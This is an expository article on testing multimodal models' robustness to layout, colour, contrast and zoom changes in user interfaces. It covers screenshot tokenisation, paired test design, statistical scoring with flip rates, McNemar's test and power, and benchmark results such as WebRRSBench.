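# Robustness of multimodal models to layout and visual style changes in user interfaces

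## How multimodal models read a screen, and what counts as a change of appearance

A multimodal model is an AI system that takes images and text as input and produces text. Its output can include screen coordinates and commands such as "click" or "scroll", so a model given a screenshot of a web page or phone app can answer a question about it, point to a button in it, or operate the software for a user. Interfaces often change in appearance while their meaning and function stay the same. For example, a shop changes the color of its buttons, or a user turns on dark mode, and most people can still use the interface as before. A model is robust to such changes if its answers and actions also stay the same. Researchers test this by deliberately altering an interface, which is called a perturbation, and comparing the model's behavior before and after.

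### From screenshot to tokens

Language models work on sequences of tokens, which in text are words or pieces of words. Software has to turn a screenshot into tokens too before the model can use it. Qwen2.5-VL, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba, is a good example because its developers published the procedure and several groups that study interfaces have tested these models or others derived from them.

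The procedure, as the Qwen Team (2025) describe it in the *Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report*, starts with resizing. The software adjusts the picture so that its height and width are both multiples of 28 pixels. A neural network, the vision encoder, then cuts the picture into square patches of 14 by 14 pixels and computes a list of numbers for each. A smaller network merges every block of four neighbouring patches into one token and passes it to the language model. One token therefore covers a square of 28 by 28 pixels, and a resized image of height H and width W yields

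tokens = (H / 28) × (W / 28).

A screenshot of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels, a common monitor size, becomes 1,932 by 1,092, which divides into 69 × 39 = 2,691 squares of 28 by 28 pixels, with one token per square. In ordinary body text, one square holds three or four letters.

Every token uses memory and computing time, so users can set a ceiling. In its instructions for the version with 7 billion parameters, Qwen gives a default range of 4 to 16,384 tokens per image and 1,280 as an example of a lower maximum. The effect of a ceiling can be worked out from the resizing code for the earlier Qwen2-VL, which is available on Hugging Face, a site that hosts models. If an image is too large, the code divides both sides by the same factor and rounds them down to multiples of 28 pixels. Under a ceiling of 1,280 tokens, the monitor-sized screenshot shrinks to 1,316 by 728 pixels, and a letter that was 16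 pixels tall is now about 11. Long pages shrink more, so a page 1,920 pixels wide and 5,500 long would become 588 by 1,680, and the same letter would be about 5 pixels tall.

Browser zoom takes effect before the screenshot is taken. At 70% zoom, the image has the same number of pixels and the model receives the same number of tokens, but each letter is 70% as tall and wide, so it covers about half as many pixels. This reduction compounds with the one from the token ceiling. At 70% zoom and under the 1,280-token ceiling, the 16-pixel letter is less than 8 pixels tall. That limits what a model can read, though it may not hurt performance on every task. *Qwen2-VL* (2024) reports that varying the image size changed the model's scores only slightly, and that larger images did not always help.

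Other models handle image size differently. According to *Not All Error Yields to Scale* (2026), the first Qwen-VL resized every image to 448 by 448 pixels, which would shrink a 1,920-pixel-wide screenshot to less than a quarter of its width. Qwen3-VL, a later member of the family, keeps the flexible sizing but uses 16-pixel patches, so each token covers more of the screen. *VTCBench* (2025) gives the token count for an 896 by 896 pixel image as 784 in Qwen3-VL and 1,024 in Qwen2.5-VL. *ID-Align* (2025) describes another method, for vision encoders that accept only one input size. The software picks the best-fitting shape from a short list, resizes the screenshot to it, cuts the result into crops and adds a small thumbnail of the whole. The longest side on the list in that paper's example is 1,008 pixels, so a 1,920-pixel-wide screenshot would lose nearly half its width or more.

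An element's position affects how the model encodes it, as does its size. The patch grid is fixed, so a button that shifts ten pixels to the right is split across the patches differently, and the numbers that represent it change even though it looks identical. In 28 of the 32 layers of Qwen2.5-VL's vision encoder, a patch exchanges information only with others in the same window of at most 112 by 112 pixels; the other four layers connect the whole screen. The model also gives locations in pixels of the input image, whereas many earlier models gave fractions of its width and height. If a redesign moves a button, the model has to output new coordinates for the same control.

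### What researchers ask the models to do

The simplest task is answering questions about a screen. For *Benchmarking MLLM-Based Web Understanding* (2025), Liu, Xiao and colleagues assembled 3,799 question-answer pairs from 729 websites. Some questions are about a page's main purpose, and others are about its most important button or the relative position of two elements.

Grounding is narrower. *GUI-Perturbed* (Wang, Sikka and colleagues, 2026) defines it as locating a target element in a screenshot, given a natural-language instruction. For example, given "Click on 'Submit' button", the model replies with a point on the screen.

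In the third job the model completes a whole task, such as booking a flight or changing a setting. It works as part of an agent, which combines the model with software that takes the screenshots and carries out the clicks, typing and scrolling. Nearly every step requires grounding, and Wang and colleagues point out that grounding errors compound because each later action depends on having found the right element. An agent that hits the right control 95% of the time and can never recover from a miss would finish a twenty-click task on about 36% of attempts. Real agents sometimes notice a mistake and go back, so this estimate is pessimistic, but it shows why a small loss in grounding accuracy matters.

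A single perturbation can affect these jobs very differently. Moving the "Submit" button to the other side of a form does not change the page's purpose, so a model that only has to state that purpose can ignore the move. But a model that has to click the button must account for its new position.

### The page behind the picture

A web browser builds a page from a tree of elements called the document object model, or DOM, in which a form might contain two text fields and a button. Separate rules, written in a language called CSS, set the colours, sizes and positions of those elements. The browser uses both to derive an accessibility tree, a text description of the controls ("button, Submit") that screen readers use to speak a page aloud to blind users. Some agents receive this tree along with the screenshot or in place of it. The tree doesn't include a button's background colour, so recolouring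 the button cannot mislead an agent that works from the tree alone.

An edit to the DOM therefore does not necessarily change how a page looks. Liu and colleagues describe layout perturbations that wrap elements in extra containers, insert hidden elements at the end of the page, and replace true buttons with generic elements that carry a button's label and role. Hidden elements draw nothing, and plain containers usually draw nothing either. Whether a replaced button looks different depends on how the page's CSS selects it. The DOM can thus change a good deal while the screenshot stays identical. If a model that receives only screenshots then gives a new answer, the edit cannot be the cause. A likelier cause is that models often choose their words with some randomness.

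CSS can do the reverse, changing almost every pixel in a screenshot without changing the page's elements or their order. For example, Bootstrap, a popular kit of ready-made website components, stores its text, background and border colours as CSS variables and gives them other values for dark mode.

### Kinds of change

It helps to sort perturbations by what differs on the screen, whatever the edit behind them.

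| Kind | What differs on the screen | Everyday cause |
|---|---|---|
| Layout | Elements move, swap order, appear or disappear | A redesign, or a trial in which a company shows visitors different versions of a page |
| Colour | Buttons, backgrounds or text take on other hues | New branding, a seasonal theme |
| Contrast | Text and background come closer in brightness, or move apart | A palette that nobody checked for legibility, a high-contrast setting |
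| Scale | The page or its text grows or shrinks | Browser zoom, a font-size preference |
| Theme or font | Many colours, shapes or letterforms change together | Dark mode, other user settings |

Colour, contrast, theme and font all count as style changes. Scale involves both style and layout, since zooming a page usually moves its elements as well as resizing them. Some experiments also combine style and layout changes. In the "style" version of their test pages, Wang and colleagues apply a new visual theme, such as one with translucent panels, and shuffle the order of elements, so a failure could come from either change.

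Research on optimised pixel attacks addresses a different problem from layout and style changes. In these attacks, someone uses a model's own responses or internal calculations to compute small changes to an image, often invisible to a person, that push the model towards a wrong output. Such attacks test what an adversary can achieve, whereas a shop doesn't choose a new colour scheme to fool a model. A model could cope with every redesign on the web and still fail under such an attack. Liu and colleagues describe their altered pages as "adversarial", but their colour test gave strong random colours to between 10% and 30% of the buttons on a page, without targeting any model.

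Pop-ups and error dialogs also differ from appearance changes because they change the correct next action. When a cookie notice covers a page, for example, the right next step is to deal with the notice. Wang and colleagues therefore treat GUI-Robust, a benchmark of such interruptions, as complementary to their own. Deceptive content, such as a fake warning, also changes more than appearance because it adds a message.

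### Contrast, and an edit that does two things

Designers measure the legibility of text against its background with a ratio that comes from the World Wide Web Consortium, the body that publishes standards for the web. W3C's *Technique G18* gives it as

contrast ratio = (L1 + 0.05) / (L2 + 0.05),

where L1 is the relative luminance of the lighter colour and L2 that of the darker one. Relative luminance is brightness on a scale from 0 for black to 1 for white:

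L = 0.2126 R + 0.7152 G + 0.0722 B.

The calculation gets R, G and B by dividing the colour's red, green and blue values by 255, which gives a number c between 0 and 1 for each, and then, for all but the darkest values, replacing c with ((c + 0.055) / 1.055)^2.4. Green has the largest weight and blue the smallest. Two identical colours have a contrast ratio of 1:1, and black on white has the maximum ratio of 1.05 / 0.05, or 21:1. W3C's *Understanding SC 1.4.3 Contrast (Minimum) (Level AA)* sets a minimum of 4.5:1 for ordinary text and 3:1 for large text, so that people with moderately low vision can read the page without special aids. These thresholds are based on human vision, and a model may start to fail at a different contrast.

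Suppose a button has white text on #0d6efd, the blue that is Bootstrap's main theme colour. The blue has a relative luminance of about 0.183, so the contrast ratio is 1.05 / 0.233, or 4.50:1, which barely meets the minimum for normal-size text. If the button changes to orange, #ff9800, and the text stays white, the background luminance rises to about 0.437 and the ratio falls to 1.05 / 0.487, or 2.16:1, which is too low even for large text.

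The edit was meant to change the hue, but it also made the label harder to read. If a model then overlooks the button, it may have relied on the blue, or it may have failed to read the word. The colour test of Liu and colleagues has this ambiguity because it changes a button's background but not its text colour. They report that recolouring reduced contrast and led models to misread button labels. An experimenter can separate the two effects by choosing a replacement colour of similar luminance. Bootstrap's standard red, #dc3545, has a contrast ratio of 4.53:1 with white text, almost the same as the blue.

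### When does an interface still mean the same?

That red solves the contrast problem but creates another, because Bootstrap reserves it for errors and dangerous actions and names its variable "danger". A "Save" button recoloured in this red would keep the same label, position, function and legibility, but a person might well hesitate before pressing it.

Whether two versions of a page mean the same thing is a judgement that depends on the question being asked. Liu and colleagues asked models to name the most important button on a page before and after recolouring, and counted an unchanged answer as robust. But designers use colour to show people which button matters most. If "Continue" is blue among grey buttons and the recolouring turns one of the grey buttons bright red, some people would change their answer too. A model that does the same is using a cue that the designer of a real page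 would have put there deliberately. If the question is about the topic of the page, the same recolouring is harmless, and a changed answer is much harder to justify.

Position also carries meaning. Readers expect the main action at the end of a form or prominently near the top of a page, and Liu and colleagues seem to have taken this into account, since they describe their layout edits as leaving the primary button in place. Some instructions depend on position. "Click on the button above 'Email'" may refer to a different control once the page is reordered, so Wang and colleagues worked out the spatial instructions after altering each page. They also checked every item by hand and kept only those with instructions that were unambiguous in all versions.

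That kind of check is enough for grounding, where there is one right control, but it cannot establish which button is the most important. The direct remedy would be to ask people the same question about both versions of the page and count an error against the model only where their answer stayed the same. Liu and colleagues compared the altered screenshots with the originals by hand, but used the models' most common choice as the reference answer.

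## How a robustness test is built and scored

Most tests of robustness to appearance changes share one design. A researcher takes a screen and an instruction with a known answer, changes one aspect of the screen's appearance in a copy, runs the model on both versions and compares the results. The original is called the clean screen, the changed copy is called the perturbed screen, and the two together are called a pair.

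Pairing matters because screens differ a lot in difficulty. If a model did worse on 400 dark pages than on 400 unrelated light ones, the cause might be harder pages rather than the dark style. A paired test avoids this by comparing light and dark versions of the same page.

### Building a pair

A robustness test starts with an item that has one right answer, which can be hard to find. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe et al., 2026) gives examples of the problem from OSWorld, a widely used set of tasks on a simulated desktop computer. One instruction was to make Times New Roman the default font. An agent changed the default for the open document, but the automatic checker required the change for all documents. Another instruction requested five addresses, but the checker accepted only a list of exactly three. When the researchers rewrote the instructions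 to state what the checkers required, the share of tasks that GPT-5 completed in all three attempts rose from 45% to 58%. Items like these are unsuitable for a robustness test because an agent may interpret the instruction one way on the clean screen and another way on the perturbed screen, for reasons unrelated to the change.

Reference answers sometimes come from other models, as in Liu and colleagues' questions about the most important button. The score then measures agreement with those models, and a mistake they all make counts as correct.

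Both copies also have to come from the same state of the page. A live site may change its adverts, prices or headlines between visits, and any of these could change the answer. Wang and colleagues avoid this by opening saved web pages in a browser controlled by a program. *OpenApps* (Ullrich, Su and colleagues, 2025) starts every run from a fresh local copy of its test apps and data.

The researcher then applies the perturbation, ideally changing only one factor. If two factors change together, as in the "style" pages of Wang and colleagues, nobody can tell which one caused a failure. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues changed even more factors at once when they tested agents on two desktops with cosmetic changes. One had a different cursor size, dock position, icon theme and time zone, and the other changed all of those and the wallpaper. A drop in performance would show that the agent is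 sensitive to at least one of the changes, but not which. The time zone also isn't purely cosmetic, since it changes the hour on the clock.

Even a single edit can have side effects. Recolouring a button can reduce its contrast, and enlarging text may push a button below the visible part of the screen. Experimenters can at least check for these effects afterwards if they record the target's contrast ratio and visible area in both copies of the interface.

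For a grounding test, the researcher also needs the target's new position, usually given as a bounding box, the smallest rectangle that encloses the element. The browser can supply it because the element normally stays in the DOM when its coordinates change. But the element may now sit behind a fixed header, or the page may contain a second "Submit" button hidden in a menu meant for small screens. If the software records the hidden button's position, the test will mark a model wrong for clicking the visible one. The instruction may also need updating if it refers to the target by its neighbours.

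The usual score for grounding is the hit rate, the share of predicted clicks that land inside the target's bounding box. Zooming out makes this criterion stricter. A button of 100 by 30 pixels shrinks to 70 by 21 at 70% zoom, so a click 12 pixels above its centre would hit the original but miss the smaller version. Some of a drop in hit rate could therefore come from the smaller target, even if the model recognises the button just as well. One way to check is to divide the distance between the click and the target's centre by the target's size. Wang and colleagues calculated such a measure and found no trends beyond those already visible in the hit rate.

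### Would a person still give the same answer?

Someone has to confirm that the answer is still correct after the interface changes. In their manual review, Wang and colleagues checked that the instruction was unambiguous, the bounding box was correct and centred on the target, the text and its surroundings looked realistic, and the page as a whole was not extremely unrealistic. They accepted targets with a small part covered.

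This kind of review catches broken items but does not measure how well people do on them, because reviewers already know the answer and have time to look for it. A better check is to have people attempt the items themselves. For example, Guan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *ComponentBench*, had a person twice complete each of their 2,910 short tasks on web controls such as date pickers and sliders, and corrected the tasks that turned out to be broken. Two more people then each completed all 278 tasks in a sample, and neither flagged any as faulty or ambiguous.

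In a robustness test, people would need to attempt both the original and altered copies of the interface, because the model's scores alone don't show whether the change also makes the task harder for people. Suppose low contrast reduces a model's accuracy by 8 points. If people also lose 8 points, the text is just hard to read, and the result gives no reason to think the model is more fragile than a person. If people lose nothing, the model has a weakness of its own.

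Before scoring, the experimenter runs the model on both copies with the same prompt, settings and image-size limit. It also helps to mix the clean and perturbed runs. If the company behind the model updates it after all the clean runs but before the perturbed ones, the effect of the update will look like an effect of the perturbation. In tests of whole tasks, a program usually judges success from the final state of the app, because an agent can complete a task in more than one way. For example, Guan and colleagues' checker for a filtering task tests whether the right filters are in force.

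### Scoring the pairs

In a constructed example with 400 pairs, the model gets 320 items right on the clean page. On the perturbed page, it gets 40 of those wrong and 20 of the other 80 right.

| | Right when perturbed | Wrong when perturbed |
|---|---|---|
| Right when clean | 280 | 40 |
| Wrong when clean | 20 | 60 |

The net drop is accuracy on the clean items minus accuracy on the perturbed ones, in percentage points. Accuracy falls from 320 to 300 out of 400, or from 80% to 75%, so the net drop is 5 points. If b is the number of pairs that turn wrong, c the number that turn right and n the number of pairs, then

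net drop = (b − c) / n.

The flip rate is the share of pairs in which the model is right in one condition and wrong in the other:

flip rate = (b + c) / n.

Here it is 60 / 400, or 15%. The two measures can differ because flips in opposite directions cancel in the net drop but add up in the flip rate. Wang and colleagues treat the net drop as a measure of robustness and the flip rate as a measure of consistency. A company that wants to know how many more tasks will fail after a redesign needs the net drop. A user who relies on one particular task may care more about the flip rate, since it doesn't help them if a different task starts to work.

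A net drop of 5 points could still be luck. McNemar's test, a standard method for paired right-or-wrong outcomes, estimates how easily chance could produce it. If the perturbation makes no difference, a pair that flips is as likely to go one way as the other, like a coin toss, and 60 flips should split roughly 30 to 30. The test statistic grows as the split becomes more uneven. The version in *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) is

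χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c).

The subtracted 1, known as the continuity correction, adjusts for using a smooth distribution, the chi-square, to convert a statistic based on the whole numbers b and c into a p-value. The p-value is the probability of a split at least this uneven if the perturbation has no effect. By convention, researchers call a result significant if p is below 0.05, which here requires a statistic above 3.84. The formula leaves out the 340 pairs that did not flip because they contain no information about which condition is better. For fewer than 25 flips, Wang and colleagues calculate the coin-toss probabilities exactly instead of using the formula.

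In the example, the statistic is 19² / 60, or 6.0, and p is about 0.014. Suppose instead the 60 flips had split 32 to 28.

| | 40 turn wrong, 20 turn right | 32 turn wrong, 28 turn right |
|---|---|---|
| Flip rate | 15% | 15% |
| Net drop | 5 points | 1 point |
| McNemar's statistic | 6.0 | 0.15 |
| p | about 0.014 | about 0.7 |
| 95% interval for the net drop | 1.2 to 8.8 points | −2.8 to 4.8 points |

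The bottom row gives an approximate 95% confidence interval for the net drop. Its half-width is 1.96 × √((flip rate − net drop²) / n), with both rates as fractions, or about 3.8 points in each case.

Another measure, self-agreement, is the share of pairs in which the model gives the same answer both times, right or wrong. Unlike the flip rate, it counts a switch from one wrong answer to another as a change. In the example, the model is right on both copies of 280 items and wrong on both copies of 60. If it gives two different wrong answers on 20 of those 60, it has repeated its answer in 280 + 40 = 320 pairs, so self-agreement is 80%, although 85% of pairs did not flip. Self-agreement doesn't require a reference answer, so it is useful for questions such as which button matters most. It can mislead on its own, though, because a model that answers "Submit" to everything has perfect self-agreement.

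When there are many versions of an interface, researchers can report the spread of success rates across them, for example as a standard deviation, which is roughly the typical distance of a version's score from the average. If five versions of an app have success rates of 80%, 78%, 82%, 79% and 51%, the standard deviation is 11.6 points. Almost all of that comes from the version at 51%, so researchers should report the individual scores too. Chance also produces some spread. With 45 runs per version and a success rate of about 60%, identical versions could show a standard deviation of up to 7 points. Ullrich and colleagues therefore compare the spread across versions with the spread of repeated runs within one version.

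### How many pairs a test needs

With 60 flips among 400 pairs, a split of 38 to 22 gives 15² / 60 = 3.75, just short of significance. The next possible split, 39 to 21, gives 17² / 60 = 4.8, which is significant. The smallest significant net drop is therefore 18 items, or 4.5 points. Real tests often have about this many pairs. Wang and colleagues use 390 in each comparison. A 4-point drop would matter to anyone who runs an agent all day, but it would not be statistically significant in such a test.

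A true drop of 4.5 points is not safely detectable either, because the observed drop will often come out below the true one. Statisticians use the word power for the probability that a test finds an effect that really exists, and they commonly aim for 80%. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) gives a formula for the smallest true difference that a paired test can detect with that probability:

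minimum detectable effect = 2.80 × √(flip rate / n).

The 2.80 is the sum of 1.96, for the 5% significance level, and 0.84, for 80% power. With a flip rate of 15% and 400 pairs, the result is 5.4 points. An observed drop of 5 points can still be significant, as found earlier, because 5.4 points is how large the true drop must be for repeated experiments to detect it 80% of the time, not the smallest observed drop that counts as significant. If the true drop were 3 points, roughly three experiments in ten would detect it.

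The flip rate in the formula means that unsteady models need larger tests. At a flip rate of 5%, the same 400 pairs could detect a true drop of 3.1 points. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, turns the calculation round to get the number of pairs that a test requires. For small drops it is approximately

n = flip rate × (2.80 / drop)².

At a flip rate of 15%, detecting a 3-point drop takes about 1,300 pairs and detecting a 1-point drop takes nearly 12,000. Very few researchers can check that many altered screens by hand.

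Kotawala also warns that a gap too small for a test to detect does not show that two models are equal. The same applies to two versions of a page. In the second case above, p is 0.7, but the interval still includes a drop of 4.8 points, so the lack of a significant effect may only mean that the test had too few items. To claim that a model is robust, an evaluator should decide in advance how large a drop would be harmless, then show that the whole interval lies below that limit. If the limit is 2 points and the flip rate is 15%, this takes about 1,440 pairs even when the observed drop is zero.

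Running several tests creates the opposite risk. Twelve independent tests at the 5% level have a 46% chance of producing at least one significant result even when no perturbation has any effect. The simplest remedy is to divide the 5% threshold by the number of tests. The p of 0.014 in the first case would remain significant as one of three tests but not as one of four.

Pooling results from several models gives more pairs, but it can overstate the evidence when the models make the same mistakes. Suppose that 36 of 400 items go from right to wrong and 24 go from wrong to right, a 3-point drop with a p of about 0.16. If three models gave identical answers, pooling them would raise the counts to 108 and 72 and lower p to about 0.009, even though the extra answers add no information. Real models don't overlap completely, but models with a common ancestor can fail on many of the same screens.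 *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing language models, recommends estimating uncertainty by resampling whole groups of related items instead of single answers. For pooled interface tests, a group would be one page with all the models' answers to it. Grouping can change conclusions. Kotawala compared neighbouring models on a leaderboard of exam-style questions and found that the test was too small to separate 4 of 9 pairs of models. After he allowed for the grouping of questions by subject, it was too small to separate 6 of the 9.

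### Running the clean page twice

A model's result on the same page often varies between runs, but all these calculations treat it as fixed. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues ran an agent based on GPT-5 ten times on the same OSWorld tasks. It completed about 78% of them at least once, but only about 36% on all ten attempts. The results of a clean run and a perturbed run of such an agent would differ on many tasks even if the perturbation had no effect.

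To measure this, an experimenter can run the clean page a second time. Guan and colleagues did so with four models on their 278 sampled tasks, testing each model with two ways of seeing and acting on the page. The overall success rate changed by at most 1.4 points between runs, but between 2.5% and 17.3% of the tasks changed outcome. GPT-5 mini, working from screenshots alone, had a 52.5% success rate in both runs, but 17.3% of the tasks changed outcome. That is more than the 15% in the constructed example, even though the page was not perturbed. For all four models, more tasks changed outcome with screenshots alone (9.4% to 17.3%) than with a set-up that also gave them information from the DOM (2.5% to 9.0%).

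Suppose two clean runs disagree on 10% of items, while a clean run and a perturbed run disagree on 15%. The perturbation accounts for roughly the extra 5 points, or about a third of the disagreements. Reporting only the 15% would make the model look far more sensitive to appearance than it is.

Simple subtraction is only a rough guide, however. Let p be the probability that an agent completes some task on the clean page and q the probability on the perturbed page. Two clean runs disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), while a clean and a perturbed run disagree with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). The difference between them is

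extra flips = (p − q)(2p − 1).

If the agent always completes a task when the page is clean and half the time when it is perturbed, the extra flips are 50%. But if p is one half, the extra flips are zero whatever q is, so a perturbation could turn an even chance of success into certain failure without raising the flip rate. The net drop would reflect that change, because on average it equals p − q. Random variation also raises the net drop as often as it lowers it, so McNemar's test remains valid without a second clean run. The flip rate and self-agreement cannot be interpreted without one.

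Keeping only the items that the model got right on the clean page distorts the net drop. An experimenter might do this because the model can't do worse on items it already fails. In the example with 10% disagreement, the model would get about 20 of the 320 initially correct items wrong on a second clean run. Accuracy on the selected items would fall from 100% to about 94%, an apparent drop of 6 points from running the same pages again.

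Some of the variation comes from the model's random choice of words, which users can reduce by setting a parameter called temperature to zero. The output can still vary because servers process requests in batches, and the batch size slightly changes how calculations are rounded. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) measured this effect on a small text model from the Qwen family. The model's preferred next token never changed when the same text was processed alone twice, but processing it in a batch of 32 changed that token at 62 of 32,640 positions (0.19%), always where the top candidates were almost tied. If such changes were independent, a 500-token output would have about a 60% chance of containing at least one, although many would affect only the wording.

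Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues removed both sources of variation by using temperature zero and calculations that do not depend on the batch. UI-TARS-1.5, an open model for operating interfaces, still completed 29.0% of tasks on an average run but only 20.5% on all three runs. The two figures would be the same if its runs had been identical. The remaining variation probably comes from the computer the agent operates, for example when a window opens slightly later than before.

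Results of single-step tests may vary much less between runs. *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks* (2026) repeated a text-based test in which models choose and fill in software commands, and found that only 0.7% to 2.7% of items ever changed outcome, depending on the model. Rewording the prompt caused far more variation than repetition did. Grounding also takes a single step, so repeated clean runs might agree almost perfectly, but this is a guess until someone measures it for the model and settings being tested. Wang and colleagues report no repeated clean run, so their flip rates may include some ordinary variation between runs.

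Repeated runs can be part of the comparison itself. To test their cosmetic desktops, Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues ran each task three times on the clean desktop. They made a second set of three by combining the first clean run with one run on each altered desktop, then compared the share of tasks completed on all three runs of a set. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, this share fell significantly, from 61.2% to 55.7%. The drops for GPT-5 (45.4% to 41.6%) and Kimi 2.5 (35.7% to 35.5%) were not significant. Ordinary variation between runs affects both sets, so it cannot easily explain Claude's drop. The comparison probably understates the effect, since one run in the altered set took place on the clean desktop.

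When experimenters cannot add many new items, they can run each copy several times and compare the averages. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) includes the number of runs per question in its formula for planning a test. Extra runs reduce the random variation in each result, but they do not make 400 pages representative of the web. For the same total number of runs, new pages give at least as much precision as repeats, so the main reason to use repeats is to avoid building and checking more pages.

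A second clean run separates the effect of the perturbation from random variation, but it cannot show which property of the perturbation caused that effect. *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* (2026) argues, from tests on text and tables, that different kinds of perturbation act largely as interchangeable noise. If the same is true of interfaces, a model might fail in dark mode only because the pixels changed, and any other change would have caused as many failures. An experimenter could test this with a trivial edit, such as moving the whole page a few pixels to the right, which changes how every element is split across the patch grid but keeps the colours the same. If this edit causes as many failures as dark mode, the dark-mode failures are not due to the darkness itself.

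## Questions about a page before and after recolouring and layout edits

Liu and colleagues built WebRRSBench, a benchmark in which a model answers the same question about an original web page and an altered copy. The first version, from September 2025, has results for 12 models. The 2026 revision has 11 models, two harsher colour tests and a different source of reference answers, so it can be used to check some of the first version's results.

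The sources of the 729 pages include earlier research datasets, a list of 500 popular websites and a gallery of web designs. Five of the eight tasks use unaltered pages, for example to test whether a model can fill in a form or spot a button that deletes an account. The other three alter the colours, the layout or the text of buttons. For the text task, Liu and colleagues added spaces and exclamation marks to button labels or swapped in lookalike characters, such as a zero for the letter "o". These changes lowered the similarity between the models' explanations of what the buttons do and the reference answers by 4.2 to 9.3 points. The text task changes the page's content, so the colour and layout tasks are more relevant here.

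### Recolouring the buttons

In the colour test, the model names the most important button in a full-page screenshot, usually the one the site's owners want visitors to press. It then does the same for a copy in which 10% to 30% of the buttons have new random background colours other than black or white.

In the first version, the right answer was whichever button most of the 12 models chose. The score was recall, the share of these reference buttons that a model named. GPT-5 fell from 75.7% on the original pages to 68.9% on the recoloured ones, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from 75.0% to 65.9%, and the open model InternVL3-78B from 74.7% to 64.0%. Qwen2.5-VL-32B fell only 2.9 points, from 42.0% to 39.1%.

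A vote among the tested models could exaggerate the drop. If the votes came from the answers about the original pages, the answers about the recoloured pages were judged against a standard they did not help set.

For the revised version, four PhD students chose the most important button on each page by majority vote. GPT-5's score fell by 6.1 points instead of 6.8, Gemini 2.5 Pro's by 8.7 instead of 9.1, and Qwen2.5-VL-32B's by 3.2 instead of 2.9. For these three models, the source of the reference answers made little difference to the drop. The revised results no longer include InternVL3-78B. The table gives the revised percentage of pages on which each of the 11 models chose the same button as the students.

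| Model | Original | 10–30% of buttons recoloured | All buttons recoloured | Low contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 72.8 | 64.4 | 55.9 | 47.6 |
| GPT-5 | 72.6 | 66.5 | 54.9 | 47.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.4 | 62.7 | 53.9 | 45.4 |
| Intern-S1 | 69.8 | 62.8 | 49.0 | 41.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65.2 | 56.5 | 46.6 | 36.2 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 62.8 | 56.8 | 48.5 | 39.4 |
| Qwen-VL-Plus | 61.9 | 57.8 | 51.7 | 41.1 |
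| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 60.8 | 56.7 | 49.8 | 42.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 40.8 | 37.6 | 49.9 | 43.3 |
| Pixtral-Large | 38.7 | 31.9 | 27.2 | 19.8 |
| Pixtral-12B | 35.8 | 30.3 | 25.7 | 18.4 |

In the colour results, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, an open model, does about as well as GPT-5 in every column. This doesn't fit Liu and colleagues' conclusion that closed models consistently outperform open ones.

Recolouring some of the buttons lowered every model's score by 3.2 to 8.7 points. The smaller drops are uncertain because each task uses only some of the 729 pages. Even with all 729, if 20% of answers flipped between right and wrong, the true drop would have to be about 4.6 points for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Better evidence that the effect is real is that all 11 models did worse, although they were tested on the same pages and may share mistakes.

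Qwen2.5-VL-32B scored higher when all the buttons changed colour (49.9%) than on the original pages (40.8%). The larger and smaller models in its family both started above 60% and lost 17 and 11 points respectively after the same change. Something specific to the 32B model, perhaps the way it phrased its answers, probably lowered its score on the original pages, so its small drop in the main test is poor evidence of robustness.

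### Which button changed colour?

A model might choose the wrong button because the important one changed colour, or because another button did and now stands out. Comparing losses in the table gives a rough way to tell these apart. If a model only went wrong when the important button changed, recolouring at most 30% of buttons would cause errors on at most about 30% of pages, so the accuracy loss should be at most about 30% of the loss when every button changes. For GPT-5 the limit is 30% of 17.7, or 5.3 points, and the actual loss was 6.1. The other nine models that lost accuracy when all buttons changed also exceed their limits, and Gemini's loss of 8.7 points is well above its limit of 5.3.

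That suggests that other buttons drew some models away from the right one, but the argument has gaps. The recolouring procedure skips small buttons, so a large, important button is more likely than average to change. On a page with three buttons, recolouring just one already changes a third of them. The paper's text also gives the share of buttons recoloured as 10% to 30%, but its algorithm uses a range of 10% to 100%. If the wider range applied to this test, the limits would be much higher and the argument would fail. Separate results for pages where the important button changed colour and pages where it did not would answer the question directly.

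### More than low contrast

Scores fell most in the low-contrast test, by 17 to 29 points for every model except Qwen2.5-VL-32B. The test's stylesheet gives the page a near-white background (#FAFAFA), light grey text (#BFBFBF) and slightly lighter grey buttons (#C9C9C9). By the formula given earlier, the text has a contrast ratio of about 1.8:1 with the background, far below the recommended 4.5:1. If the words on the buttons are the same grey as the other text, their contrast with the button is only 1.1:1, which makes them nearly invisible. The screenshots show full pages, so the letters may also be small when the model receives them.

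Besides changing contrast, the same procedure removes up to five text labels at random and marks about a quarter of the buttons as icon-only, which presumably hides their words. If the most important button loses its words, neither a person nor a model can read its name from the picture. Some of the 25 points that GPT-5 lost may come from such pages, but the published totals don't show how many.

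### Answers that changed without changing the score

Liu and colleagues also measured self-agreement, the share of pages on which a model named the same button on both copies. In the first version, it ranged from 53% to 78%, so every model changed its answer on at least 22% of pages, including GPT-5, whose recall fell by only 6.8 points.

Some of these changes may be ordinary variation between runs, since Liu and colleagues set the temperature to zero but do not report repeating the clean run. *Characterising divergence between heuristic and language-model ratings of mobile user interface quality* (2026) recommends repeated queries as a baseline for the related task of having models rate phone screens.

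### Editing the layout

In the layout test, the model summarises the main purpose of a page before and after small edits to its DOM. A correct summary can be worded in many ways, so scoring it is harder than checking the name of a button. Liu and colleagues use TF-IDF to measure how much the model's wording overlaps with that of a reference summary.

TF-IDF gives every word in a text a weight. The weight rises with the number of times the word occurs in that text and falls with the number of other texts that contain it, so "the" counts for little and "mortgage" for a lot. If a word has weight a in the model's summary and weight b in the reference, the similarity of the two texts is

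similarity = Σab / (√Σa² × √Σb²),

where each sum runs over all the words. Two texts with no words in common score 0, and two identical texts score 1, or 100 on the scale in the paper.

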